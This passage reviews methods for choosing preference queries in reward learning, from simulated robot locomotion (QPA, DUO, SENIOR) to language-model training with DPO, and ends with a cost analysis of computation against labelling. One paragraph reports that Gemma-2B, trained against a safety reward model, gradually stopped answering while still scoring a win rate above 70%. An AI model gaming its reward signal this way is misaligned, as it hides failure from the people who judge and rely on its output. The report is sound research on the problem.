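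Suppose a robot has learned to walk, but its memory still contains clips of its early falls. Two reward models estimate the probability that the first clip in a pair is better. They predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair of falls, and 0.7 and 0.3 for a pair of recent clips with different gaits. The pair of falls has four times the variance and more than four times the information gain, so either score would select it. The judge's answer would help to rank the two falls, but improving the policy requires a comparison of the gaits.

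Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small navigation task, where an agent must move between two points in a plane. The learner could make eight queries, one at a time, about five-step clips. After the first query, the clips that PEBBLE chose, whether at random or by disagreement, mostly showed places that the current policy no longer visited. A version that asked only about the latest behaviour learned significantly better. Its learned reward differed from the true one but discouraged detours more strictly.

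The researchers then measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the selected clips on three locomotion tasks. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's usual queries. In their experiments, PEBBLE chose from a pool of 100 trajectories. If a learner picks two clips at random from 100 equally long trajectories, the chance that both come from the ten most recent is only 1%.

This explanation does not apply to the 2017 result. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods don't have the problem, because their queries already compare recent behaviour. Selecting queries by disagreement must therefore have had another weakness in those experiments.

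### Asking only about recent behaviour

The remedy is to keep only the latest trajectories in the pool, usually the last ten, and pick pairs from them at random. This takes almost no computation because the learner doesn't have to score any candidates. It can also train one reward model instead of three. In the standard B-Pref software, the only change is a smaller buffer.

The full method, called QPA, makes two further changes. It takes half of the critic's training data from the latest trajectories. It also cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each labelled pair and trains the reward model on those. The snippets provide more training examples without asking more questions, but each update of the reward model processes 20 times as many pairs.

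Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE on nine tasks, with simulated labels and five runs per method. PEBBLE chose queries using the disagreement among three reward models. The table gives some of the results, with success rates in the last two rows and returns in the others.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE with disagreement | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
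| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| HalfCheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58.4% | 65.0% | 91.6% |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 79.6% | 84.4% | 100% |

QPA had the higher average on all nine tasks. On the walking task, it did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE with 150. The evidence from robot-arm tasks is much weaker because QPA led by only five to seven percentage points and most standard deviations were around 40.

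The new query rule is responsible for only part of these gains. SURF, an earlier method, also creates extra training data from each label but chooses queries by disagreement. With 150 labels it scored 830 on the walking task, close to QPA's 862. However, when Hu and colleagues added only the query rule to PEBBLE, its performance on three locomotion tasks improved considerably. QPA also learned the running task better than PEBBLE did from 100 labels provided by two people.

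### Likelihood instead of recency

Age is only a rough guide to relevance. A policy may still behave as it did 50 trajectories ago, or it may have changed completely since the last ten. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, therefore measure how likely the current policy would be to produce each stored trajectory $\tau$:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability (or probability density) that the policy gives to the recorded action. DUO then chooses queries in three steps:

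1. It subtracts the average $O$ from each trajectory's $O$, sets negative results to zero, and samples trajectories in proportion to what remains. It cuts these trajectories into segments and pairs them at random.
2. It trains three reward models and discards every pair for which all three favour the same segment. It ranks the other pairs by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probability.
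3. It groups the top-ranked pairs by their step-by-step differences in predicted reward and asks about one pair from each group, which avoids redundant questions within a batch.

If four trajectories have log-likelihoods of −100, −200, −300 and −400, the average is −250. DUO would sample the first trajectory 75% of the time, the second 25% of the time, and the others never.

Computing the likelihoods adds little work. A million stored steps require a million passes through the policy network, about as many as 1,000 of the 1,024-step batches that Hu and colleagues used to train their policies. An off-policy learner typically processes tens of thousands of such batches between rounds of questions.

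The uncertainty score in the second step has a better theoretical basis than entropy, which also includes the judge's own inconsistency. But with only three models, it is almost the same as ordinary disagreement. If the three predictions span a range of $R$, their variance is between $R^2/6$ and $2R^2/9$. The two scores can therefore rank a pair of queries differently only if the wider range exceeds the other by less than about 15%.

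The agreement filter has a larger effect, and it can remove useful questions. In the earlier two-model example, a comparison with predictions of 0.99 and 0.59 offered more information gain than one with predictions of 0.7 and 0.3. DUO would discard the first comparison because both models favour the same segment.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five baselines, including QPA and PEBBLE, on seven tasks, with budgets from 200 to 10,000 queries and five runs per method. DUO had the highest final returns on two of the three locomotion tasks, and QPA was slightly ahead on the third, HalfCheetah. With 1,000 labels, a four-legged robot trained with DUO walked about as well as one trained on the true reward. DUO also did best on three of the four robot-arm tasks. On the fourth, door-open, every method ended at a similar success rate, but DUO learned faster and used only about 2,760 queries,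 while the others used nearly their whole budget.

Some of DUO's lead comes from the timing of its queries. The third step often selects fewer queries than a round allows, which leaves more of the budget for later behaviour. When Feng and colleagues spread out the baselines' queries in a similar way on the four-legged robot, all the baselines improved, but DUO stayed ahead. Lee and colleagues had found little benefit from changing the schedule, but the alternatives they tested followed fixed formulas and did not adjust to how varied the available queries were.

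Removing any of DUO's three steps made it worse, so uncertainty was still useful for choosing among clips that resembled the current policy's behaviour. QPA doesn't use uncertainty and chooses among them at random. But when the teacher sometimes gave wrong answers, QPA did slightly better than DUO on the four-legged robot.

In a small test, the four-legged robot had to stand and wave its right hind leg. A real person who already knew the task answered 150 queries for each method. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. Because only one user took part, the test gives little evidence of how large the advantage would usually be.

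### Clips with clearly different movements

An uncertain pair may also be uninformative because hardly anything happens in it. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that stays almost still. The reward models may disagree about such a clip, but a person learns little from watching it and may label it wrongly.

SENIOR selects pairs of clips by their movement rather than by the reward models' uncertainty. It first estimates how tightly the robot hand's positions cluster within each clip and keeps the 30% of pairs with the most spread-out positions. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and picks the pairs whose directions differ most. For two 50-step clips, the clustering estimate needs about 5,000 simple distance calculations and no neural network.

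The published formula for the second score is flawed because it finds the main direction by principal component analysis, which identifies a line but not which way the robot moves along it. Two identical movements can therefore score as perfectly alike or exactly opposite, depending on the signs the software chooses. Ignoring the sign would prevent this, but the score would then treat movements to the left and to the right as identical.

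Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks with 250 or 1,000 simulated labels and five runs per method. They added it to PEBBLE, which otherwise chose queries by entropy, and to MRN, which also adjusts the reward model according to the critic's performance. The table shows final success rates as percentages.

| Task | PEBBLE | QPA | PEBBLE with SENIOR | MRN | MRN with SENIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
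| Door-lock | 82 | 90 | 92 | 60 | 98 |
| Window-close | 60 | 26 | 98 | 66 | 100 |
| Handle-press | 42 | 80 | 94 | 62 | 100 |
| Window-open | 20 | 36 | 68 | 44 | 90 |
| Door-open | 60 | 60 | 80 | 38 | 100 |
| Door-unlock | 52 | 28 | 84 | 52 | 96 |
| Average | 53 | 53 | 86 | 54 | 97 |

QPA averaged no better than PEBBLE here, despite its extra snippets and emphasis on recent data. It did much better on handle-press but much worse on window-close and door-unlock. Recent behaviour may be less useful on tasks like these, where an arm that hasn't yet found the handle can produce many clips in which nothing relevant happens.

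SENIOR raised PEBBLE's average by 33 percentage points by combining query selection with an exploration bonus, which rewards the robot for visiting places that are common in the labelled clips but rare in its own experience. When Ni and colleagues added the two parts to MRN separately, each improved on MRN alone, and the two together worked best. Query selection mattered more on door-lock, and the exploration bonus mattered more on handle-press.

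These results don't test whether people find the chosen clips easier to compare, because the simulated teacher answered every question correctly, however similar the clips were. Any gain from better queries must therefore have come from what the clips showed. The advantage could be larger with real judges if the chosen clips led them to make fewer mistakes. Making 10% of the answers wrong on two tasks sharply reduced performance with both SENIOR's selection rule and QPA.

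### What recent behaviour leaves out

A reward model trained only on recent clips may be wrong about everything else. Hu and colleagues offer a bound to explain why this need not matter. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error in the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let $\alpha$ be the critic's own estimation error there. The average error in the estimated values is then at most

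$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the values. This bound doesn't include reward errors in states that the policy never visits.

But the bound only covers how accurately the critic evaluates the current policy. Improving the policy requires comparing its usual actions with ones it rarely takes, and the learned reward for those rare actions could be far off. Online learning corrects some of these errors automatically. If the reward model overrates an unfamiliar behaviour, the policy will tend to move towards it, which brings it into the pool of recent clips, where a judge can correct the mistake. But if the model underrates a good behaviour, the policy will tend to avoid it, and the learner may never query it.

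Hu and colleagues tested the objection by drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the entire stored history, and performance on locomotion tasks declined. They argue that old data contains good behaviour only by chance, so searching it wastes labels. In another experiment, the judge kept answering questions throughout training, and QPA often learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, so a reward model can evidently be very useful without being accurate everywhere.

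The pool can also be too small. Reducing it from ten trajectories to five didn't always help, perhaps because the clips became too similar to make informative pairs. The policy also needs to keep trying new things. QPA's underlying algorithm rewards the policy for some randomness in its actions, and QPA performed worse without that reward.

Old behaviour is also a poor test of the objection, because the reward model most needs to be right about what the policy might do next. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward models were reliable on behaviour similar to their labelled clips but not on new behaviour from the policy's exploration. Errors on behaviour just outside the policy's usual range directly misled its next updates. Their method sends the policy into nearby regions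 with little data, then asks about a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. It used labels and simulation more efficiently than the baselines. This is compatible with QPA's results, since a query about unfamiliar behaviour close to the policy's own can be useful even if a query about behaviour the policy has abandoned is not.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, favour clips that the current policy is likely to produce, as DUO does, but warn against relying on this alone. The guidance can become too local, and the reward model can overfit its early labels, which leads to overestimated values. Their method, PoLiCER, counters this by selectively resetting the reward model and the critic trained on it. It uses the critic's outputs to decide when to reset, not to score queries, so its success against earlier methods on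 locomotion and robot-arm tasks is not evidence for critic-based query selection like OPRIDE's.

Another way to widen the pool is to train several policies at once. *PB²* (2025) trains a main policy to maximise the learned reward alongside others meant to behave differently, and builds its queries from recent trajectories of all of them, so the clips are both current and varied. However, the extra policies need their own training and simulation, much like the candidate policies in IDRL, so this approach lacks QPA's main practical advantage of choosing queries with almost no computation.

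## Does choosing queries help when training language models?

Training a language model can take several times fewer labels when the comparisons are chosen well. In one broad study of selection rules, however, the savings came from rules that pair a good response with a bad one, and asking about the most uncertain pairs produced worse language models than asking about random pairs.

A language model is a policy that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A query consists of a prompt and two responses, and the judge picks the better response. The Bradley-Terry formula works as before, except that each response gets a single reward instead of a sum over steps. The learner can also generate new responses on demand, without a robot or a simulator. Sampling 100 responses to a prompt gives it 4,950 pairs to choose from.

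The reward model is usually a pretrained language model, the backbone, with a small head that outputs a reward. The backbone has learned useful features from large amounts of text, so the head needs far fewer labels than a network trained from scratch. A full covariance matrix is infeasible for models with billions of parameters, so researchers often freeze the backbone and estimate uncertainty only in the head, as in the shared-backbone ensembles and the Pythia-70M test of last-layer Laplace.

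Freezing the backbone works well only if its features suit the task. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a frozen backbone did worse than methods that adjust the whole network when both started from a general-purpose language model. The frozen-backbone methods improved greatly when the backbone had already been tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million preference pairs. Much of the success of a head trained on a few thousand labels may therefore come from the data used to tune its backbone.

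### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network has an extra input, a randomly drawn index $z$. With $z$ fixed, it is an ordinary reward model that assigns the reward $r(x, y \mid z)$ to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Each new draw of $z$ gives another plausible reward model, so the spread of rewards across draws measures epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble is a simple example, in which $z$ selects one of the heads.

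Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, train such a network by minimising

$$\lambda \lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert + \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(\theta \mid D, z)\big],$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss on the labels $D$ for a given index and $\tilde\theta$ is the random starting value of the head's parameters. The second term makes the network fit the labels for every index. The first keeps the indices different from one another, like the similar penalty on ensemble heads in *RewardUQ*.

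They compared four ways of choosing two responses to each prompt. All but the first choose from 100 candidates.

- Passive exploration samples two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most between indices, which is ensemble disagreement.
- Double Thompson sampling draws an index and takes the best response under it, then draws more indices until one favours a different response.

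Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer queries than passive exploration to reach high performance, and it also beat the other two methods. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax can waste queries on responses that earlier answers have already shown to be poor. Their test suited a method that looks for the best response, because the reward model mainly had to be accurate about the top candidates. The language model was never updated. It wrote a set of responses and returned the one with the highest estimated reward.

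*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) also trained the language model, which had about nine billion parameters. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched a standard method that used 200,000. But the standard method collected all its labels on responses from the starting model, while the new system updated both models after every 64 queries. The new system also added a small positive constant to each training signal, because earlier online methods collapsed after some training. The tenfold saving in labels therefore includes the effects of these changes as well as query selection. A fairer baseline for the selection rule is the researchers' own online version, which has the same updates and constant but queries two of 16 responses at random.

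In both studies, a reward model built on a larger language model answered the queries and also scored the results.

### Batches of similar prompts

With language models, a batch of the highest-scoring queries may contain twenty similar requests to fix a spreadsheet formula. Scoring the batch by joint information gain would account for the overlap, but even approximating it takes a lot of computation at this scale.

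A cheaper correction adds a term for the entropy of the selected prompts' features, which is high when the prompts are spread out. One can estimate this entropy from the distances between neighbouring prompts, which leads to a score such as

$$u(x) + \beta \log d(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is the uncertainty about the query, $d(x)$ is the distance from the prompt's features to the nearest ones already selected, and $\beta$ sets the weight. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. A query with an uncertainty of 0.5 at a distance of 0.1 scores 0.27, while one with an uncertainty of 0.4 at a distance of 1 scores 0.40, so the learner picks the less uncertain but more unusual prompt.

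The features come from the backbone and need no labels. The entropy term can therefore keep a batch varied even when the heads' uncertainty estimates are poor. But it doesn't measure whether the variety is useful, so a garbled prompt may score well simply because it is unlike the others.

### Pairing good responses with bad ones

Many studies train the language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If the judge prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$, the loss is

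$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far $\pi$ moves away from it. Minimising this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The labelled pairs are thus the policy's own training examples. A reward model, by contrast, can use what it learned from the labelled pairs to score any number of other responses.

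*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests nine selection rules. Thirty language models from 12 families each responded to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, an ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone estimated the responses' rewards and their uncertainty, a rule chose two responses, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers then used each rule's labelled pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The scores below are improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The language-model score is the average over four benchmarks.

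| Rule | Pair it selects | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that could be best, one that could be worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible difference in reward | +0.120 | +0.339 |
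| MaxMin | Best and worst after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 for language models and 0.02 for reward models as significant. For the language model, infomax and double Thompson sampling were significantly worse than random choice. The two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, were much better. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules, the language model outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

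The new rules choose queries that score poorly on information gain. If the learner is 99% sure which response the judge will prefer, the answer can provide at most 0.08 bits of information on average. But DPO needs clear examples of what to write and what to avoid. The researchers found that double Thompson sampling often compared two strong responses, and they argue that such close comparisons give a weaker and noisier training signal.

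It is less clear whether the learner needs to estimate uncertainty. DeltaQwen uses no labels. It pairs responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and a model with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. It still had the highest language-model score. It did badly at training reward models, and its lead disappeared with two alternatives to DPO, so the new rules are more versatile. However, none of the nine rules picks the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards without using uncertainty. Including such a rule would be the obvious way to test what the ensemble contributes.

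More than half of double reverse Thompson sampling's lead over random choice came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Its lead was 0.031 on mathematics and 0.022 on following instructions. The method saves only labels, because it still involves generating 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total.

### Letting the model label the easy cases

*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) reduces labelling in another way, on mathematics and physics problems with definite answers. The language model solves each problem eight times. CoAct then provisionally marks a response with the most common answer as preferred and one with the least common answer as rejected. In each of four rounds, a judge checks 300 of these pairs, and the model trains on the checked pairs and the remaining pairs with consistent answers.

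Some of the 300 problems are those on which the model's answers varied most. The rest are problems on which the answers agreed but whose features are far from those of problems the judge has already confirmed. This second group was meant to catch errors that the model makes consistently, and it did. In the last round, 83% to 87% of these pairs were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% when the researchers picked the least consistent pairs from the same set. The judge was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers.

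After four rounds, CoAct had the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks with both language models in the study. The percentages of correct answers for Llama3-8B were as follows.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Random pairs | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Pairs chosen by an earlier uncertainty rule | 39.4 | 13.1 | 14.9 |
| Pairs chosen by CoAct, judge's labels only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
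| Full CoAct | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

CoAct's selection rule on its own beat random choice on two benchmarks and did slightly worse on the third. An earlier rule, which combines the entropy of the model's responses with its uncertainty about the preference, did better than CoAct's rule on all three. CoAct's overall lead therefore came mainly from the extra data, which included pairs the model had labelled itself and new problems it had written. The results suggest that selection can still help on such problems, because the earlier rule beat random choice on all three benchmarks using only the judge's labels.

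### When random choice does as well

The first negative result came from Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles of reward models with 417 million parameters on human comparisons of summaries. They started each network from the same pretrained model with a new final layer and trained all its layers. For each query, the learner drew 16 stored comparisons at random and chose one by predictive entropy, ensemble disagreement or Thompson sampling. With 4,096 labels and five runs per method, none of the three produced significantly more accurate reward models than random choice.

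To find out why, the researchers trained a model on all the human labels and had it label the data for new ensembles. They then knew the true probability of each answer and could measure each ensemble's error. Disagreement between the networks was only weakly related to this error. The rank correlation rose from 0.25 with three networks to 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained 13% of the variation in error.

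Selecting queries may also have had little room to help, since a model of the same size trained on the whole set of nearly 93,000 comparisons agreed with people on only 62% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The learner could choose only from existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving acknowledge that this may underestimate the benefit of selection.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test with newer models. The researchers trained four language models, the largest with seven billion parameters, using an online version of DPO in which the current model writes the candidate responses. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Each run used 10,000 prompts and 625 training steps, and each setting had three runs. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5.

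The active rule first keeps the prompts for which the model's responses have the highest entropy. It then picks the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is the log-ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss. Neither step measures epistemic uncertainty. For example, a request for a poem gives high entropy however many labels the learner has, because many different poems would be good.

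In 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random choice had a higher average win rate against the starting model than the active rule did, and in the other 10 it had a lower one. Which method did better depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge | Random ahead | Active rule ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (three versions) | 6 | 0 |
| DeBERTa, a weaker reward model | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork, a stronger reward model | 4 | 5 |
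| Beaver, a safety reward model | 0 | 3 |

Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The active rule also took about 20 times as long, with each round of querying and training taking 181 seconds instead of nine.

A high win rate did not always mean a better model. In one run with Beaver as judge, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. By step 500 it returned nothing for any of the 16 test prompts, yet its win rate was above 70%. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 percentage points on general benchmarks when trained on random pairs with Beaver or DeBERTa as judge, but almost nothing with the active rule. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable, but their instruction-following results don't consistently support this. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost nine points with the active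 rule and gained one with random pairs.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

Researchers have directly tested two of the possible explanations by changing one thing at a time. The first is the choice of evaluator. In Oh and colleagues' tests, switching judges changed which method won. The second is whether success means a better reward model or a better policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the labelled pairs infomax chose produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs did, but a much worse language model. The training algorithm also matters. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with the two alternatives to DPO than with DPO, but only with large datasets.

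The candidate pool is a plausible explanation but still needs a controlled test. Oh and colleagues argue that responses from the current model are so informative that random pairs work well, much as random pairs of recent clips did for simulated robots in QPA. Responses from a single model may also differ too little in quality for a rule that selects pairs with large differences to help, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* drew on 30 models of very different sizes. But Dwaracherla and colleagues found a large benefit with candidates from one model, so not every kind of selection needs a varied pool.

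Oh and colleagues also suggest that strong pretrained models leave little for selection to improve. Xu and colleagues' results partly support this. Four of their methods differed only in which pairs the judge labelled. When they replaced Llama3-8B with the stronger Qwen3-4B, the gap between the best and worst of these four shrank from 4.8 to 1.0 percentage points on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 0.8 on MATH. On WebInstruct, however, it grew from 5.3 to 8.4. Qwen3-4B started at 88% on GSM8K and 36% on WebInstruct, so the room left for improvement may matter more than the model's general strength.

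Gleave and Irving attributed their result to the ensemble members all starting from the same pretrained model and so making similar mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) supports part of this explanation with evidence that shared pretraining data limits the diversity of reward models. But shared pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Dwaracherla and colleagues' reward models shared an entire frozen backbone and their uncertainty estimates still helped.

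Gleave and Irving's study is also the only one of these selection experiments that used human labels. Language models or reward models supplied the labels in all the studies that found a benefit.

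## When is a costlier uncertainty estimate worth the labels it saves?

Careful query selection saves money when the labels it saves would have cost more than the extra computation. The computation can cost more than all the labels in an experiment if each comparison takes a few seconds. But if each takes an expert ten minutes, saving a few dozen labels can pay for even the 60 extra hours of computing that IDRL added to each locomotion run.

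### Where the computation goes

In each round of querying, the learner refits the reward model, builds a posterior, scores the pool and, in some methods, trains candidate policies or critics. The table shows how the work in each step grows, leaving out constant factors such as segment length and the number of training passes. The reward model has $d$ parameters, $k$ of them in its last layer. The learner has $n$ labels, $M$ sampled models or ensemble members, and $P$ candidate pairs. The filter tracks $z$ combined parameters.

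| Method | Refit the reward model | Build the posterior | Score the pool | Train policies or critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $nd$, once at the end | None | None | None |
| Ensemble | $Mnd$ | None | $MPd$ | None |
| Dropout | $nd$ | None | $MPd$ | None |
| Full Laplace | $nd$ | $nd^2 + d^3$ | $Md^2 + MPd$ | None |
| Last-layer Laplace | $nd$ | $nk^2 + k^3$ | $Pd + Pk^2$ | None |
| Last-layer MCMC | $nd$ | $nk$ for each step of the chain | $Pd + MPk$ | None |
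| Gaussian process | Part of the posterior | $n^3$ | $Pn^2$ | None |
| Subspace filter | None | $dz + z^2$, newest label only | $Mdz + MPd$ | None |
| Neural IDRL | $nd$ | $nk^2 + k^3$ | $Pd + Pk^3$ | Three extra policies |
| OPRIDE | $Mnd$, less with shared layers | None | $M$ values per trajectory | $M$ critics, with more steps before each query |

These formulas show how the amount of computation grows, but not which step takes longest at a given size. In Zhou and Biyik's tests of full-network Laplace, scoring the pool took about 8 trillion multiplications per query (100 models × 150,000 pairs × 100 steps per pair × roughly 5,500 parameters). That is nearly 50 times the work of inverting the Hessian, yet scoring took almost none of the six minutes per query. Scoring is a simple calculation that a graphics processor (GPU) can do in parallel, so a larger pool would have added little time.

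With last-layer MCMC, by contrast, active selection added three and a half minutes per query. Scoring can't explain the increase, because the pool and the number of samples were the same. The sampler adapts its computation to the shape of the distribution, so it may have needed more per step on the posteriors that active queries produced.

### The break-even rule

Extra computation pays when

$$\text{extra computing cost} < \text{labels saved} \times \text{price of a label}.$$

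The labels saved are the extra ones a less compute-intensive method would need to train an equally good policy. Most studies instead compare policies after equal numbers of labels, so readers have to estimate the saving from the learning curves by comparing how many labels each method needs to reach the same performance. The saving can also be negative, as on a few locomotion tasks where IDRL did worse than random queries and no label price would justify its extra computation.

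GPU rental prices vary widely. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives October list prices of $1.35 an hour for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100, both Nvidia data-centre processors. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised H100 price of $3.53 for the same month, well above what customers paid. The newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour by late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

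At the other extreme, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists an RTX 3090, the older card that Yang and colleagues used for OPRIDE, at about $0.04 an hour. But it also lists an H100 at $0.16, a seventeenth of the transaction price, so such offers are a poor basis for a budget.

If an ordinary judge costs $20 an hour and answers in four seconds, each label costs 2.2 cents. If an expert costs $100 an hour and takes ten minutes, each label costs $16.67. These wages are illustrative, not market rates. The table gives the number of labels IDRL would have to save to cover the cost of 60 extra GPU-hours.

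| GPU and hourly price | Extra computing cost | Quick labels to break even | Expert labels to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, $0.039 | $2 | 105 | 1 |
| A100, $1.35 | $81 | 3,600 | 5 |
| H100, $2.74 | $164 | 7,400 | 10 |
| B200, $9.52 | $571 | 26,000 | 35 |

If labels are quick, a judge could answer all 1,400 of IDRL's comparisons in about an hour and a half, for $31. IDRL's extra computation costs more than twice that on an A100. At that labeling speed, IDRL would break even only if random queries needed about 5,000 labels to match it. If random queries needed twice as many labels as IDRL, the savings would cover the extra computation only if each answer took more than ten seconds.

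The same 1,400 comparisons would take an expert 233 hours and cost about $23,000. Saving five comparisons would pay for the A100, and saving 35 would pay for the B200. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends IDRL when saving queries matters more than saving computation.

The 2017 figures support the same conclusion for quick labels. Christiano and colleagues rented a machine with 16 processor cores and one K80 GPU for $700 a month, or about $0.96 an hour. At that rate, 60 hours of computing cost $58, while an hour and a half of labelling at the minimum wage they used cost $11. They argued that saving more labels already brought diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as non-expert feedback. An A100 now costs only about 40% more per hour than their machine did, and it is far faster.

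### How much extra computation to buy

It is usually possible to do only some of the extra computation. For the swimming robot in the Corridor tasks, increasing the number of updates to IDRL's candidate policies from one to four gave most of the benefit and added about three hours. Increasing it from four to 20 added about 17 hours and hardly helped. For the four-legged robot, the later updates took about 25 hours but were more useful, more than halving the remaining regret.

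Another option is to spend the money on more labels. OPRIDE's score on the "hammer" task rose by half when its budget went from ten queries to 20. Ten more quick labels from an ordinary judge cost 22 cents, so a strict limit of ten makes little economic sense. Ten more labels from an expert cost $167, which makes a method that works well with only ten much more attractive. Adding queries also raises the computing bill, because OPRIDE trains its critics for longer before each successive query.

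Hu and colleagues proposed choosing at random from recent clips. This takes less computation than scoring a pool, so it is worth using if it saves any labels at all.

### Paying someone to wait

Runtime also matters if the judge has to wait for the model to update before seeing the next question. A rented GPU costs a few dollars an hour or less, but an idle expert may cost $100 an hour. The next table adds the judge's pay for the average time per query in Zhou and Biyik's active runs to the price of each label, using the same assumed wages and leaving out the computing bill.

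| Method | Wait per query | Quick label, with waiting | Expert label, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0 | $0.02 | $16.67 |
| Subspace filter | 12 seconds | $0.09 | $17.00 |
| Ensemble | About 1 minute | $0.36 | $18.33 |
| Full-network Laplace | 6 minutes | $1.99 | $26.52 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 13 minutes | $4.36 | $38.34 |

When labels are quick to give, waiting soon becomes the main expense. Even the filter quadruples the cost of such a label, and Laplace multiplies it by 90. An expert's label costs only 2% more with the filter and 10% more with the ensemble.

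IDRL's updates in the Corridor tasks averaged about two hours per query, compared with six to nine minutes for the simpler methods. That is too long for a person to sit and wait, so such a learner has to send its queries at intervals. On the locomotion tasks, IDRL averaged 3.4 minutes per comparison and the other methods averaged 51 seconds. Most of that time went to training policies, and the learner made more of its queries early in the run, so these averages don't show how long a person would wait between queries.

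With OPRIDE, the judge waits longer between questions as the critics' training gets longer. If a million training steps take an hour and the two critics train one after the other, the wait is about one minute for the first question and 12 minutes for the last.

### Larger batches, older estimates

Asking several questions at once spreads each wait over the whole batch. If an answer takes time $t$, an update takes time $u$, and each batch contains $b$ questions, a judge with wage $w$ costs

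$$w\left(t + \frac{u}{b}\right)$$

per label. With 60 queries in batches of ten, the total wait falls from 5.9 hours to 35 minutes for Laplace, and from 13 hours to 78 minutes for MCMC. This assumes that an update takes as long after ten answers as after one, which is roughly true for methods that retrain on all the labels anyway. The price is that the learner chooses the tenth question without using the nine answers before it.

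The judge does not have to wait if the learner updates on one batch while the judge answers the next. Christiano and colleagues ran labelling and training in parallel this way. To keep the judge busy, answering a batch must take at least as long as an update, so each batch needs at least $u/t$ questions. At four seconds per answer, that is about three questions for the filter, 15 for the ensemble, 89 for Laplace and 195 for MCMC.

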